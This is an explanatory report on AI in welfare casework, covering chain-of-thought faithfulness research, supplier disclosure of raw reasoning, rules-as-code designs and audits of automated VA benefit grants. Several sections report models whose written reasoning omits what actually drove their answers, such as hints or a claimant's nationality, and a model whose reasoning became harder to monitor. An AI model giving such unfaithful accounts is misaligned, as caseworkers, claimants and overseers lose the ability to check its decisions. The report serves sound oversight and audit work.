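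Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus does very poorly on one test and almost perfectly on the other. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, most of which gave the model no reason to go wrong. A consistent pair also shows only that the reasoning could be faithful. The hint test is more relevant to casework, where a reader wants to know whether the written reasoning will reveal something in the file that changed the outcome.

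Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question: does an explanation help someone predict what the model will do next? They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair differed in one or two details. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

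score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found similar results when they gave the predictors the chain of thought instead of the explanation.

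So the explanations are informative, but much of the information does not depend on a model's access to its own workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced an explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible account of the case, whichever model wrote it.

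The explanations also misled all five predictors into a wrong guess in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It carried straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and the men died again, though under its stated principle it should have carried straight on.

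Such failures were not generally linked to sensitive characteristics. In the income data, changing a person's sex, race or age made a misleading explanation no more likely than usual, but changing their education or occupation made one more likely. This is mildly reassuring for a benefits office. But the income cases came from the 1994 US census, and the score is an average. Mayne and colleagues say an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

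### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) make a more basic challenge in the title of their paper, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. Checking whether a metric works requires cases where the faithfulness of the model's reasoning is already known. Such cases are usually unavailable, and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) accepts that existing metrics are therefore only proxies. For example, a test can show that an answer changes when the written reasoning changes, without showing that the reasoning describes what the model did.

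Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built BonaFide, a collection of chains of thought with known labels. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes the part that uses misleading hints. Each hint points to a wrong answer, and the collection includes only traces that end in that answer, so there is little doubt that the answer came from the hint. Expert annotators marked a trace as faithful if it acknowledged the hint, and unfaithful if it left the hint out or credited an invented source. Of 1,016 traces from ten models, 889 (87.5%) were unfaithful. Because the researchers selected the traces this way, that figure does not estimate how often models are unfaithful in general. A metric that called every trace unfaithful would also score 87.5% on this set, without being able to tell faithful traces from unfaithful ones.

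Some popular tests of faithfulness agree poorly with labelled traces. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On a set of logic questions, the early-answering test scored between −0.15 and 0.13 across four models, and the adding-mistakes test scored between 0.06 and 0.30. An agency should not accept a supplier's claim of "faithful reasoning" if it rests on tests that perform this poorly.

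The labels have weaknesses too. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* warns that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound, because people cannot see a model's internal workings either. BonaFide reduces this problem by planting a hint as the cause, but it counts a trace as faithful only if it mentions the hint, a rule that Zaman and Srivastava dispute. A metric that did well on BonaFide would be able to detect an unmentioned hint, but it might still miss the effect of a claimant's nationality, which nobody planted and which may be subtler.

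### Useful for finding errors, weak as an explanation

People disagree about chains of thought partly because they want different things from them. Mayne and colleagues argue that imperfect explanations are worth keeping because they help to predict behaviour. Barez and colleagues reply, in effect, that a plausible story is not an explanation if it is sometimes unrelated to the model's computation, and that readers will trust it too much. Both can be right, because the text can help a reader find a mistake without explaining how the model reached its decision.

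If a trace gives Daniel's pay period as 1 to 14 June, a caseworker can compare it with the payslip and catch the error. This works even if the trace is unfaithful, because the caseworker is only checking the dates. But a letter telling Daniel that his benefit fell because of his earnings makes a claim about how the decision was reached. If something else produced the figure, that explanation is false, even if every other fact in the letter is true. A rule trace avoids this problem because it comes from the calculation itself.

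Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that each claim needs its own evidence, and their experiments show why. In one, they altered a pattern in a model's internal activity linked to a step in its written reasoning about software security. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they altered random patterns, so the step probably had some connection with the computation. Yet a jury of three language models could not reliably tell whether the analyses were right, even when given the correct answers. The jury's grade matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while marking every analysis correct would have matched it in 53%. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

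In another experiment, a reader of the reasoning could tell which answers a hint had changed, but a simple rule applied only to the final answers could identify them too. The test detected no added benefit from reading the reasoning. A council that wants to know whether traces help its caseworkers should therefore compare caseworkers who see the traces with those who see only the output and the documents.

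Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting a bad output than for certifying a good one. If a trace cites an irrelevant fact or misquotes a document, the caseworker has good reason to stop. Even if the trace looks sound, the caseworker has to check the evidence, and the decision record should give the caseworker's own grounds.

### What agencies receive from suppliers

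An agency can inspect only what its supplier provides. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning from a processed version, such as a supplier's summary, and from the explanation shown on the user's screen. A summary may omit hesitations and changes of direction that would have warned a caseworker, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

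An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can usually keep the full text of the model's reasoning. The leading commercial developers share less. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. In an audit of public disclosures up to mid-October 2026, they rated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as only partly open to outsiders on raw reasoning and model design. In the clearest case of fuller access, developers gave raw reasoning to METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms.

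A council that buys one of these companies' models as an ordinary customer should therefore expect a summary of the reasoning or nothing, unless its contract promises the full text. What a company provides may differ between its products, so the council needs written confirmation for the one it is buying. Some tools produce no separate reasoning. GPT-4o, which Open Rights Group identified as the model behind the Home Office's asylum tools, writes out its steps only if instructed to.

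The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning text. In his tests of open-weight models, Young searched for words acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, a caseworker who sees only the answer is less likely to see the hint acknowledged.

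Developers have begun to publish more about faithfulness, and some of the results are discouraging. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect problems by reading the reasoning. OpenAI also reported that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and the results suggested that its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations.

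Anthropic said in 2025 that it had no viable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. Its latest system cards, the documents published with new models, include a score for unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that these scores consistently show some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically publish faithfulness results in its safety reports. It described the reasoning of its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, as legible and informative but harder to monitor than that of past models.

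Davies and Bearman rate all three companies' faithfulness disclosures as partial. The companies test mostly their own models and use different methods, so their figures don't show which model gives the most faithful account. The figures are an even weaker guide to how a model will behave on a council's files. The council can learn something about that itself, and can start without the supplier's raw reasoning.

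### A test with paired case files

Suppose Daniel's council uses a model to recommend whether a friend who often stays overnight counts as a claimant's partner. The council takes 1,000 old files, removes the outcomes, and copies each one, changing only the claimant's nationality. It chooses two nationalities with the same entitlement, so the change should not affect the recommendation. It then runs all 2,000 files through the same version of the model with the same instructions.

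In 960 pairs the two recommendations agree. In the other 40 they differ, which is 4% of the total. Reviewers read the trace behind the less favourable recommendation in each of those 40 pairs and find that 4 mention nationality as a reason:

(40 − 4) ÷ 40 = 90%

On the face of it, the traces omit nationality's influence in 36 of the 40 changed recommendations (90%), so a reviewer who looked for bias by reading traces would have found only 4 cases. The changed recommendations are reason enough to stop using the model for this question while the council investigates, whatever the traces contain. If the supplier provides only summaries of the traces, the council can still count the 40 changes, but it cannot tell whether nationality was missing from the trace itself or only from the summary.

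The 90% is uncertain because it rests on only 40 changed outcomes, and the true share could plausibly lie between about 77% and 96%. A bigger problem is that the same file can produce different recommendations on different runs, which is why *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests that treat a single run as definitive. If the council ran 1,000 unchanged files a second time and 25 recommendations changed, nationality would account for only about 15 of the 40. If the four cases that mentioned nationality were among those 15, the share that left it out would be 11 out of 15, or 73%.

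The council can deal with this by running every file several times, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their questions. It can also check the direction of the changes, since random changes should split about evenly between the two nationalities. If 30 or more of the 40 changes went against the same nationality, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven only about once in 450 tests.

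Reviewers should also check the four mentions against a sample of traces from the 960 unchanged pairs, because a model may note every claimant's nationality when it summarises a file. If a tenth of those traces refer to nationality in the same way, the four mentions are probably routine and do not show that the model relied on it, so all of nationality's influence may have gone unstated.

The 960 matching pairs also don't prove that nationality had no effect. It may have made a refusal more likely without changing the result. The copies still contain the claimant's name, place of birth and any letters in another language, which can suggest a nationality that the file no longer gives, so a model that responded to those details would pass the test.

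The test doesn't show which recommendation in a pair was right, or what the model did instead of following its stated reasons. It cannot identify which past claimants lost money because of their nationality, but it gives the council reason to look for them and the auditors a place to start sampling. Its result applies only to the model version and instructions that the council tested. Whether a difference is unlawful is a legal question that depends on the decision. In an asylum claim, a change in the result would not be evidence of bias, because nationality properly affects the outcome by determining which country's conditions matter.

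For the question about Daniel's friend, the council could stop giving the model the claimant's nationality. It would then have to test again with names and places of birth changed, because other parts of the file may still indicate nationality.

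## Giving reasons that can be checked against the rules

A council that cannot rely on a language model's account of its own reasoning can use a mixed design, in which the model only extracts facts from the documents. A program then applies written rules to those facts, and the rule trace supplies the reasons. These reasons match the calculation, but they can still rest on a wrong fact or a wrong rule.

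### Daniel's claim in a mixed design

The model reads Daniel's payslip and returns his pay (£600) and the pay period (1 to 28 June), along with where each appears on the page. It does not work out his weekly pay or recommend an award. The program divides the £600 by four, applies the housing-benefit formula to reach the award of £154 a week, and records each step in the rule trace.

A template puts these figures into the letter. Daniel can dispute the £600 or the dates by sending a clearer payslip, and his adviser can dispute the £10 disregard by citing the regulations, without either of them needing to know how the model works.

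The council can also run the program with other figures to see what would change the result. For example, Daniel's benefit would stop if he earned about £387 a week or more.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a similar design for matching patients to clinical trials. A model extracts values from the patient's record, and a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) decides whether the patient is eligible. The solver also returns its derivation, the assumptions it made about information missing from the record, and the easiest set of changes that would reverse the result. It labels each criterion as satisfied, violated or deferred. In Daniel's claim, "single person" would be an assumption until a caseworker decides whether his friend counts as a partner, so the council could hold the award until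 then.

The trial-matching system also looks for extracted values that contradict each other. Suppose the model reads Daniel's payslip as covering two weeks, but the payslip lists 48 hours of work and his contract gives 12 hours a week. Those hours imply four weeks, so the program can flag the conflict before it calculates anything. A model then rereads the record and proposes the smallest correction that fits. If the model finds no such correction, the system keeps the solver's result. A benefits office should pass the claim to a caseworker instead.

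### Why a program should apply the rules

Language models can read documents and apply rules, but one reason for a council to use a separate program for the rules is that legal rules often contain exceptions to exceptions. In an invented example, a claimant who is away from home for more than 13 weeks loses her benefit unless she is in hospital, but the hospital exception does not apply if she has let out her home.

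*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested eight language models on rules with exceptions, using 225 scenarios that covered two UK immigration requirements, a fictional law on certifying spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly and rejected applicants who qualified in the other seven. When the researchers ran those seven scenarios ten times each, the model got all 70 answers wrong. Warning the model about the problem in the prompt cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

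By April, the model was getting most of the seven right, although its product name was the same and the supplier had not announced a new version. A council that had tested the model in March would have been using one that behaved differently in April without knowing it, whereas a rules program changes only when someone changes the rules.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, the company that developed the rule engine they compared with the models, so their results should be read with some caution. The engine scored 100% on the 225 scenarios because it follows the same rules that define the right answers. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks. The engine beat three leading models on these cases, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. Models released since the study may do better, and in the study itself GPT-5.4 matched the engine on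 a harder set of 20 insurance scenarios.

### Probabilities and yes-or-no law

A rules program needs definite facts, which the documents do not always provide. Leonelli's Glassbox proposal would handle doubt by feeding the extracted facts into a Bayesian network of statutory conditions. The network would treat each reading by the model as a clue of limited weight:

odds after the reading = odds before × likelihood ratio

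Suppose the rest of the file makes it 80% likely that Daniel is single, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model then reads a letter as mentioning a partner, which it is three times as likely to do if he has one. The odds that he is single fall to 4 to 3, or about 57%. A program that treated the model's reading as fact would put the chance at zero.

Leonelli also proposes that the network start with all the central conditions, such as income and residence, and leave one out only after confirming that it is irrelevant. If the model chose which conditions were relevant, a misreading could lead it to omit the condition that would have revealed the mistake.

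The difficulty comes when the network has to combine the conditions. If a benefit has four independent conditions and each is 95% likely to be met, the probability that all four are met is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

The law still requires the council to either pay or refuse each claim. If the scores are accurate and the council pays everyone with a score of 81%, 19 of every 100 people it pays will be ineligible. If it refuses them all, it will turn away 81 of every 100 who qualify. A caseworker normally avoids this problem by deciding whether each fact is more likely than not, then applying the rule to the facts as found. On that approach, all four conditions are met and the claim succeeds.

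Leonelli's example shows that the combined figure can easily mislead. It assigns probabilities of 0.91, 0.97, 0.88 and 0.83 to four conditions, and 0.87 to eligibility. If the law requires all four conditions, the probability of eligibility cannot exceed the lowest of these, 0.83, and it is about 0.64 if the conditions are independent. A network could let strong evidence on one condition make up for weak evidence on another, but a statute that requires all four does not allow this. Nobody has built or tested Glassbox, so its designers could still correct this.

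The separate probabilities are more useful for deciding what to check. In Leonelli's example, a caseworker would start with the income evidence, at 0.83, then record whether the condition is met and let the rules determine the outcome.

### Turning law into code

Someone has to write the rules that the program applies. Writing legislation as a program, now known as rules as code, goes back at least to 1986, when researchers encoded the British Nationality Act. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for this purpose. Its developers used it to write the whole calculation of French family benefits, which draws on 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

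They then compared their program with the same calculation in OpenFisca, an open-source rules engine. The two handled the income cap differently, which by law does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. Writing the rules a second time, directly from the law, can therefore expose mistakes that testing a single program would miss.

*Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* used a similar method on a system whose source code the researchers could not obtain. They wrote their own version of the calculation and interviewed the officials who draft housing law. They found small, unnoticed programming choices, which they classed as imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". These choices are not in the statute but can affect what people receive.

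Public bodies have used rules as code mainly to inform people. In 2014, France launched Mes Aides, an online simulator that estimated what benefits people might be entitled to but did not decide claims. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) reports that the government merged it into a broader platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority. *Turning policy into logic* describes 18 months of trials that GovCMS, the Australian government's website service, ended in September 2025. Staff found that coding a policy often exposed gaps and ambiguities in it. They also wrote each rule in plain English and showed users those statements as the reasons for their result. GovCMS now lets agencies connect their websites to OpenFisca. Neither source reports whether benefit decisions became more accurate.

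Old systems can be much harder to check. An Australian audit of the age pension found that staff could not independently recalculate what the system paid. According to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules*, the agency told auditors in 2024 that it had no document listing the pension's business rules, and it trained staff to trust the system's calculations. A rule trace from such a system would be hard to compare with the law, because nobody could look up what a given rule was supposed to do.

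Replacing an old system is risky too. Services Australia spent A$191 million on a new engine for calculating welfare payments and abandoned it in July 2023. iTnews' *Centrelink's canned $191m engine took minutes to do what existing system did* reports that the engine processed only 784 claims, always in parallel with the old system, and took minutes to do what the old system did in seconds. The agency had also significantly underestimated how many business rules the old system contained, according to InnovationAus' *Centrelink payments engine rebuild paused as budget runs dry*. An agency may therefore do better to document and recode one benefit at a time.

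Language models can help with the coding. Researchers at Georgetown University tried using them to turn American food-assistance and Medicaid policies into software. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* concludes that people must review the results. A missing exception is especially hard to spot because the rest of the code may still work. But one review of the code can serve thousands of claims, whereas a council that has a model apply the law to each claim must review every answer.

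### Checking a letter against the law

Coded rules can also be used to check a notice after it is written. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) built such a check for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A language model translated each provision of the state's rules into a logical statement and kept the citation with it. The model then translated the reasoning in the claimant's notice. A solver tested whether the rules, the facts, the notice's reasoning and the outcome could all be true together.

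In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was over the limit for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit), and the limit was $2,082. The solver reported that the notice was consistent with the rules. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the provision on income limits.

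They did the same with 50 cases from the state's hearing records, which gave 100 tests. The solver classified every test correctly in four of the five subject areas and 90% in the fifth, student status. It was worse at identifying the provision involved. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income, the subject of the San Diego case.

These tests were fairly easy, because a real agency is unlikely to write that it approved a claim because the person earns too much. It is more likely to use the wrong limit or overlook an exception. The San Diego hearing record gives two income limits, $1,354 for ordinary claims and $2,082 for a category with looser rules. The man's income was over both. If it had been $1,700, the result of the check would have depended on which limit the researchers' system had taken from the record. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that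 formal checks reveal violations even in notices that look reasonable, but they created the contradictions they report.

A failed check means that the stated reason does not justify the outcome, though the decision may still be right for another reason. A letter can pass the check and still be incomplete, because giving one valid ground for refusal and omitting a second creates no contradiction.

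### A true reason that does not help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied how such omissions affect the person who receives the letter. In one constructed case, a family applies for American public housing. It has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained the refusal by citing the assets and the correct regulation. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

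The explanation is true, but it lacks recourse validity, which Arunkumar V defines as follows. Let *x* be the refused application and *C* the facts that the explanation cites, excluding what the person is applying for. The explanation has recourse validity if the rules would approve some application *y* that differs from *x* only in *C*. Here *C* contains only the assets, and no change to them would lead to an approval.

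A program can run an equivalent test. It lists every minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, and checks that the explanation cites at least one changeable fact from each set. The family's case has two such sets, one containing the assets and the other the home, so the explanation must cite both. If all the grounds for refusal share a changeable fact, citing it is enough.

To see how often models fail this test, Arunkumar V coded seven rule systems. Four control access to computer systems, and three cover American food assistance, public housing and student aid. The study drew 30 refusals with several grounds and 30 with one ground from each system, for a total of 420. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations, though the larger ones explained only refusals with several grounds. Another model identified the facts each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether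 changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and 95% of those labels matched the program's verdicts.

For refusals with several grounds, checking whether the cited reasons were correct barely helped identify explanations with recourse validity. The study scored each check by how often it would rank a randomly chosen explanation with recourse validity above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A check that the explanation gave a true reason scored 0.49. Three language models acting as judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct, because they rated nearly all of them correct. When asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would lead to an approval, the best judge scored 0.97 and the worst 0.67. Quality staff who review refusal letters could ask the same question.

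When a refusal had several grounds, 23% to 70% of the explanations from each of the 11 small open models had recourse validity, compared with 44% to 97% for four larger ones and 92% to 99% for the five frontier models. On the three benefit programmes alone, the frontier models ranged from 87% to 99%. They also did worse as the number of grounds rose, averaging 84% when there were four or more.

Asking three small models to say what the person should change made little difference. Asking models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the share by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The three small models did best, averaging 95%, when they received a complete list of the reasons from the rules program. This supports the mixed design, in which the program finds the reasons and the model does no more than word the letter.

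Thirteen models also wrote explanatory letters to the applicant. Their recourse validity ranged from 37% to 95%, but this is a generous standard, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even if the letter never suggests that change. Following the advice exactly as written would have succeeded in only 8% to 56% of cases. Some refusals rest on facts that a person cannot reasonably change, such as immigration status. In the public-housing rules, such facts were enough by themselves to cause 86% of the possible refusals with several grounds. A letter should say plainly when the applicant has nothing to change, but the study did not measure whether the models' letters did.

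Arunkumar V constructed the cases from simplified rules and gave every combination of facts equal weight, so these percentages are not rates for real claimants. Real refusals may be much less likely to have several grounds. An agency with a rules program could find out by counting the grounds in its past refusals.

### What a correct rule trace can hide

Extraction errors occur before the rules run, and the trace repeats them. If a model reads each fact correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about 10% of claims that need ten facts will contain at least one wrong fact, even though the program applies the rules correctly. The letter should therefore show the extracted facts and the document each came from, so that the claimant can correct any that are wrong.

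Some legal terms also require judgement, as the question about Daniel's friend does. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that welfare law contains open-ended standards and exceptions that formal rules cannot fully capture.

A rule trace can also be accurate when the rule itself is unlawful, as it would have been with Robodebt's averaging. A consistency check may miss this problem too. The CalFresh check used California's administrative manual, which turns federal and state law into detailed instructions for counties. If a paragraph of the manual were unlawful, a notice that followed it would pass. Someone has to compare the manual with the legislation to find the error. In Australia, a review published in August 2025 examined whether the rules coded into a welfare compliance system could be traced to law and policy, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent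 assurance review* (2025). The review did not cover staff decisions or partner agencies' systems.

### Choosing rules, a model or a mixture

The best arrangement depends on the question, and one claim can contain several kinds.

| Kind of question | Example from Daniel's claim | Arrangement | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | How much do earnings of £150 reduce his benefit? | Rules alone | The rule trace |
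| Evidential | What period does the payslip cover? | A model extracts the dates, rules look for conflicts, and a caseworker settles any doubt | The document, the extracted value and any correction |
| Discretionary | Should the council recover an overpayment if repaying it would leave him in hardship? | A caseworker decides within limits set by rules | The caseworker's written grounds |

A model on its own is suitable for work that does not determine anyone's entitlement, such as sorting incoming letters or finding the page that mentions a tenancy date. Using one alone to refuse a claim is hard to justify, because the council would have to trust it both to interpret the facts and to apply the law. If a scheme receives only a few dozen simple claims a year, its rules may not be worth coding, because a caseworker with a checklist and a calculator can produce equally good reasons for less money.

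A programmer could turn a question of judgement into a clear one by defining a partner as anyone who stays three nights a week. If the law contains no such threshold, the program would be applying a rule that nobody had authority to make, even though it would decide Daniel's case instantly and produce a tidy trace. The council can instead use the number of nights to choose which claims a caseworker should look at, and leave the caseworker to decide whether the friend is a partner.

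## Auditing automated decisions from their records

A rule trace can be accurate while the facts or the rule behind it are wrong, so someone has to go back over finished cases to learn how often this happens. An audit of automated decisions can follow seven steps:

1. Define the population, meaning the full set of decisions that the findings will cover.
2. Draw a random sample, taking extra cases where errors seem more likely.
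3. Decide each sampled case again from the original evidence.
4. Compare the result with the decision record and the letter.
5. Classify each error by its consequences.
6. Trace it to the rule, instruction or software version that caused it.
7. Search all the records for other cases with the same fault.

In April 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General published a review of survivors' benefits that the US Veterans Benefits Administration had granted using software alone. That review illustrates every step except the final search, which the same office's 2025 review of burial benefits illustrates better.

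### Which cases to check

The survivors' benefit is a monthly payment to the families of people who died because of their military service. The software applies fixed rules to the application and the death certificate, writes the letters for the claims it grants, and leaves the other claims to staff.

The inspectors started with 8,488 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024, of which an estimated 8,119 were within the review's scope. This population includes no refusals or claims that the software passed to staff, so the review cannot show how often eligible families were refused, or waited longer because the software failed to recognise a good claim. Measuring either would require separate samples.

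Early testing had suggested that the software made more mistakes when high blood pressure was a cause of death. The inspectors therefore drew 80 cases from the 1,003 grants involving high blood pressure and 80 from the remaining 7,485. A simple random sample of 160 would have included only about 19 such cases.

If a fault affected one in ten blood-pressure grants and no others, a simple random sample of 160 would miss it completely about 15% of the time, whereas a sample with 80 blood-pressure cases would miss it less than once in 4,000 attempts. The inspectors then had to weight the results, because each blood-pressure case in the sample represented about 12 grants and each of the others about 89.

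### How many cases to check

If a share *p* of decisions contains a certain error, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an error in 2% of decisions, a sample of 148 falls just short of a 95% chance, and 149 is enough:

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.951

| Share of decisions with the error | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
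| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of decisions an agency has made hardly affects how many it needs to check, unless that number is small. An agency that made only 300 decisions, six of them wrong, would need to check 117.

The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, an error that occurs in 2% of cases is as hard to find as one that occurs in 1%, and they need to review 299 cases. The formula also gives only the number of cases needed to find an error, and measuring how common the error is takes many more. To estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 750 cases.

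### Deciding each case again

The reviewer should begin with the documents and the law, because the software's own account may look sound. *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a case in which the software approved payments of $22,692 to a veteran's family. It attributed the veteran's death to hypertension, but the cause was pulmonary hypertension, a different condition that affects the arteries of the lungs. The agency needed a medical opinion to connect the two. The software presumably matched the word "hypertension". If so, a rule trace would have shown a condition linked to military service, a matching cause of death and a correctly applied rule.

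The reviewer then checks the letter against what the law requires. For these claims, the agency must summarise the evidence it considered and identify any favourable findings, which are conclusions that support the claim, such as that the veteran's service qualified or that the claimant was an eligible spouse. These findings bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error.

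The inspectors sorted their findings into three classes. Monetary errors were breaches of the law that led to a wrong payment. Legal errors were breaches of the law, whether or not they affected anyone's entitlement. Procedural deficiencies were breaches of the agency's own manual that did not affect entitlement. One decision could have all three.

| Defect | Sampled decisions affected, out of 160 | Central estimate for all 8,119 | Figure the inspectors reported |
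|---|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation that the manual then required | 159 | 8,107 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter omitted favourable findings | 145 | 7,166 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet listed information in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | About 6,500 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 | At least 190 |

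### Why "98% wrong" is misleading

The headline of WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) presents the first row of this table as a rate of ruined claims, but the row measures defective paperwork. The true rate of defective paperwork may be higher than 98%, because all 160 sampled decisions failed the evidence requirement and 98% is the bottom of the inspectors' range for the whole population.

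The figure is far higher than the rate of wrong outcomes. The inspectors found that the evidence supported most of the grants, and their central estimate is that about 5% involved a wrong payment. A typical family received the correct amount with a letter that did not properly explain it.

The reported minimum of 2% is also easy to misread. The sample contained only nine wrong payments, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 124 to 713 decisions and $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The inspectors' central estimates were 418 decisions and $6.7 million, but they chose to publish a cautious lower limit of 189 decisions and $2.7 million. A lower limit is fair when an inspector is accusing an agency of wasting money, but an agency planning how many cases to look for should use the central estimate and budget for the possibility of more.

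The $2.7 million includes underpayments, although WHQR and Nieberg both describe it all as overpayment. One of the errors was failing to pay surviving spouses an extra amount for a carer's help.

The defective letters still matter. If the agency later reconsiders an award, people cannot rely on the facts it accepted unless they know what those facts were. They will also find it hard to check when payment should start if they don't know when the agency received each document.

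Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer, told WHQR that if a refusal letter omits a legally required item, the decision is not final and the claim remains pending. If she is right, some families could still receive benefits dated from their original claim. The review covered only grants, so it does not indicate how many.

### Why the defects lasted

In April 2020, an analyst at the agency reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The office responsible closed the report that month without changing anything. It reasoned that the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the death certificate, so together they would meet the legal duty. But the software also used other evidence, such as proof that the claimant was the veteran's spouse, and often listed it in neither document. The inspectors examined 20 decisions from September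 and October 2025 and found similar errors.

The agency's reviewers were unlikely to reopen the question during routine quality checks, because they used a weaker checklist for automated claims. When staff decided a claim, reviewers checked the summary of evidence, the development of the claim and whether the overall decision was appropriate. For an automated claim, they mainly checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. They did not check automated claims for favourable findings, dates of receipt or an adequate explanation.

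A letter that exactly reproduced a faulty template could therefore pass. The agency's manual did not distinguish between automated and other decisions, and officials confirmed that the same standards applied to both.

After the inspectors presented their early findings in March 2025, the agency removed the requirement for a long explanation from its manual, so the lack of one no longer counted as a defect, even though the software had not changed. The inspectors agreed that a short explanation is often enough, but pointed out that the software cannot identify the cases that need a longer one. About 7,900 decisions that broke the old rule might comply with the new one, so an auditor who compares error rates from different years should apply the same standard to all of them.

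### The agency's objections

The agency told the inspectors that its automated decisions complied with all legal requirements. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. This argument fails because the findings appeared in neither. The letters had a section headed "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred the reader to a general attachment about the legal criteria. The agency's staff had accepted the inspectors' conclusion on this point in May 2025.

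The agency also objected that the inspectors had not explained why they thought blood-pressure claims were more prone to error, or how the two samples compared. The inspectors replied that they had reached no such conclusion about blood-pressure claims. They said they had taken extra blood-pressure cases to test an early suspicion, and that the agency had not objected when they explained the method at the start.

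The agency was right that a comparison would have been useful, and the published totals are enough to work one out. Given the weights, five of the nine wrong payments must have been in the blood-pressure sample and four in the other, for error rates of about 6% and 5%. Samples of 80 are too small to distinguish rates that close, so the review neither confirmed nor ruled out the early suspicion.

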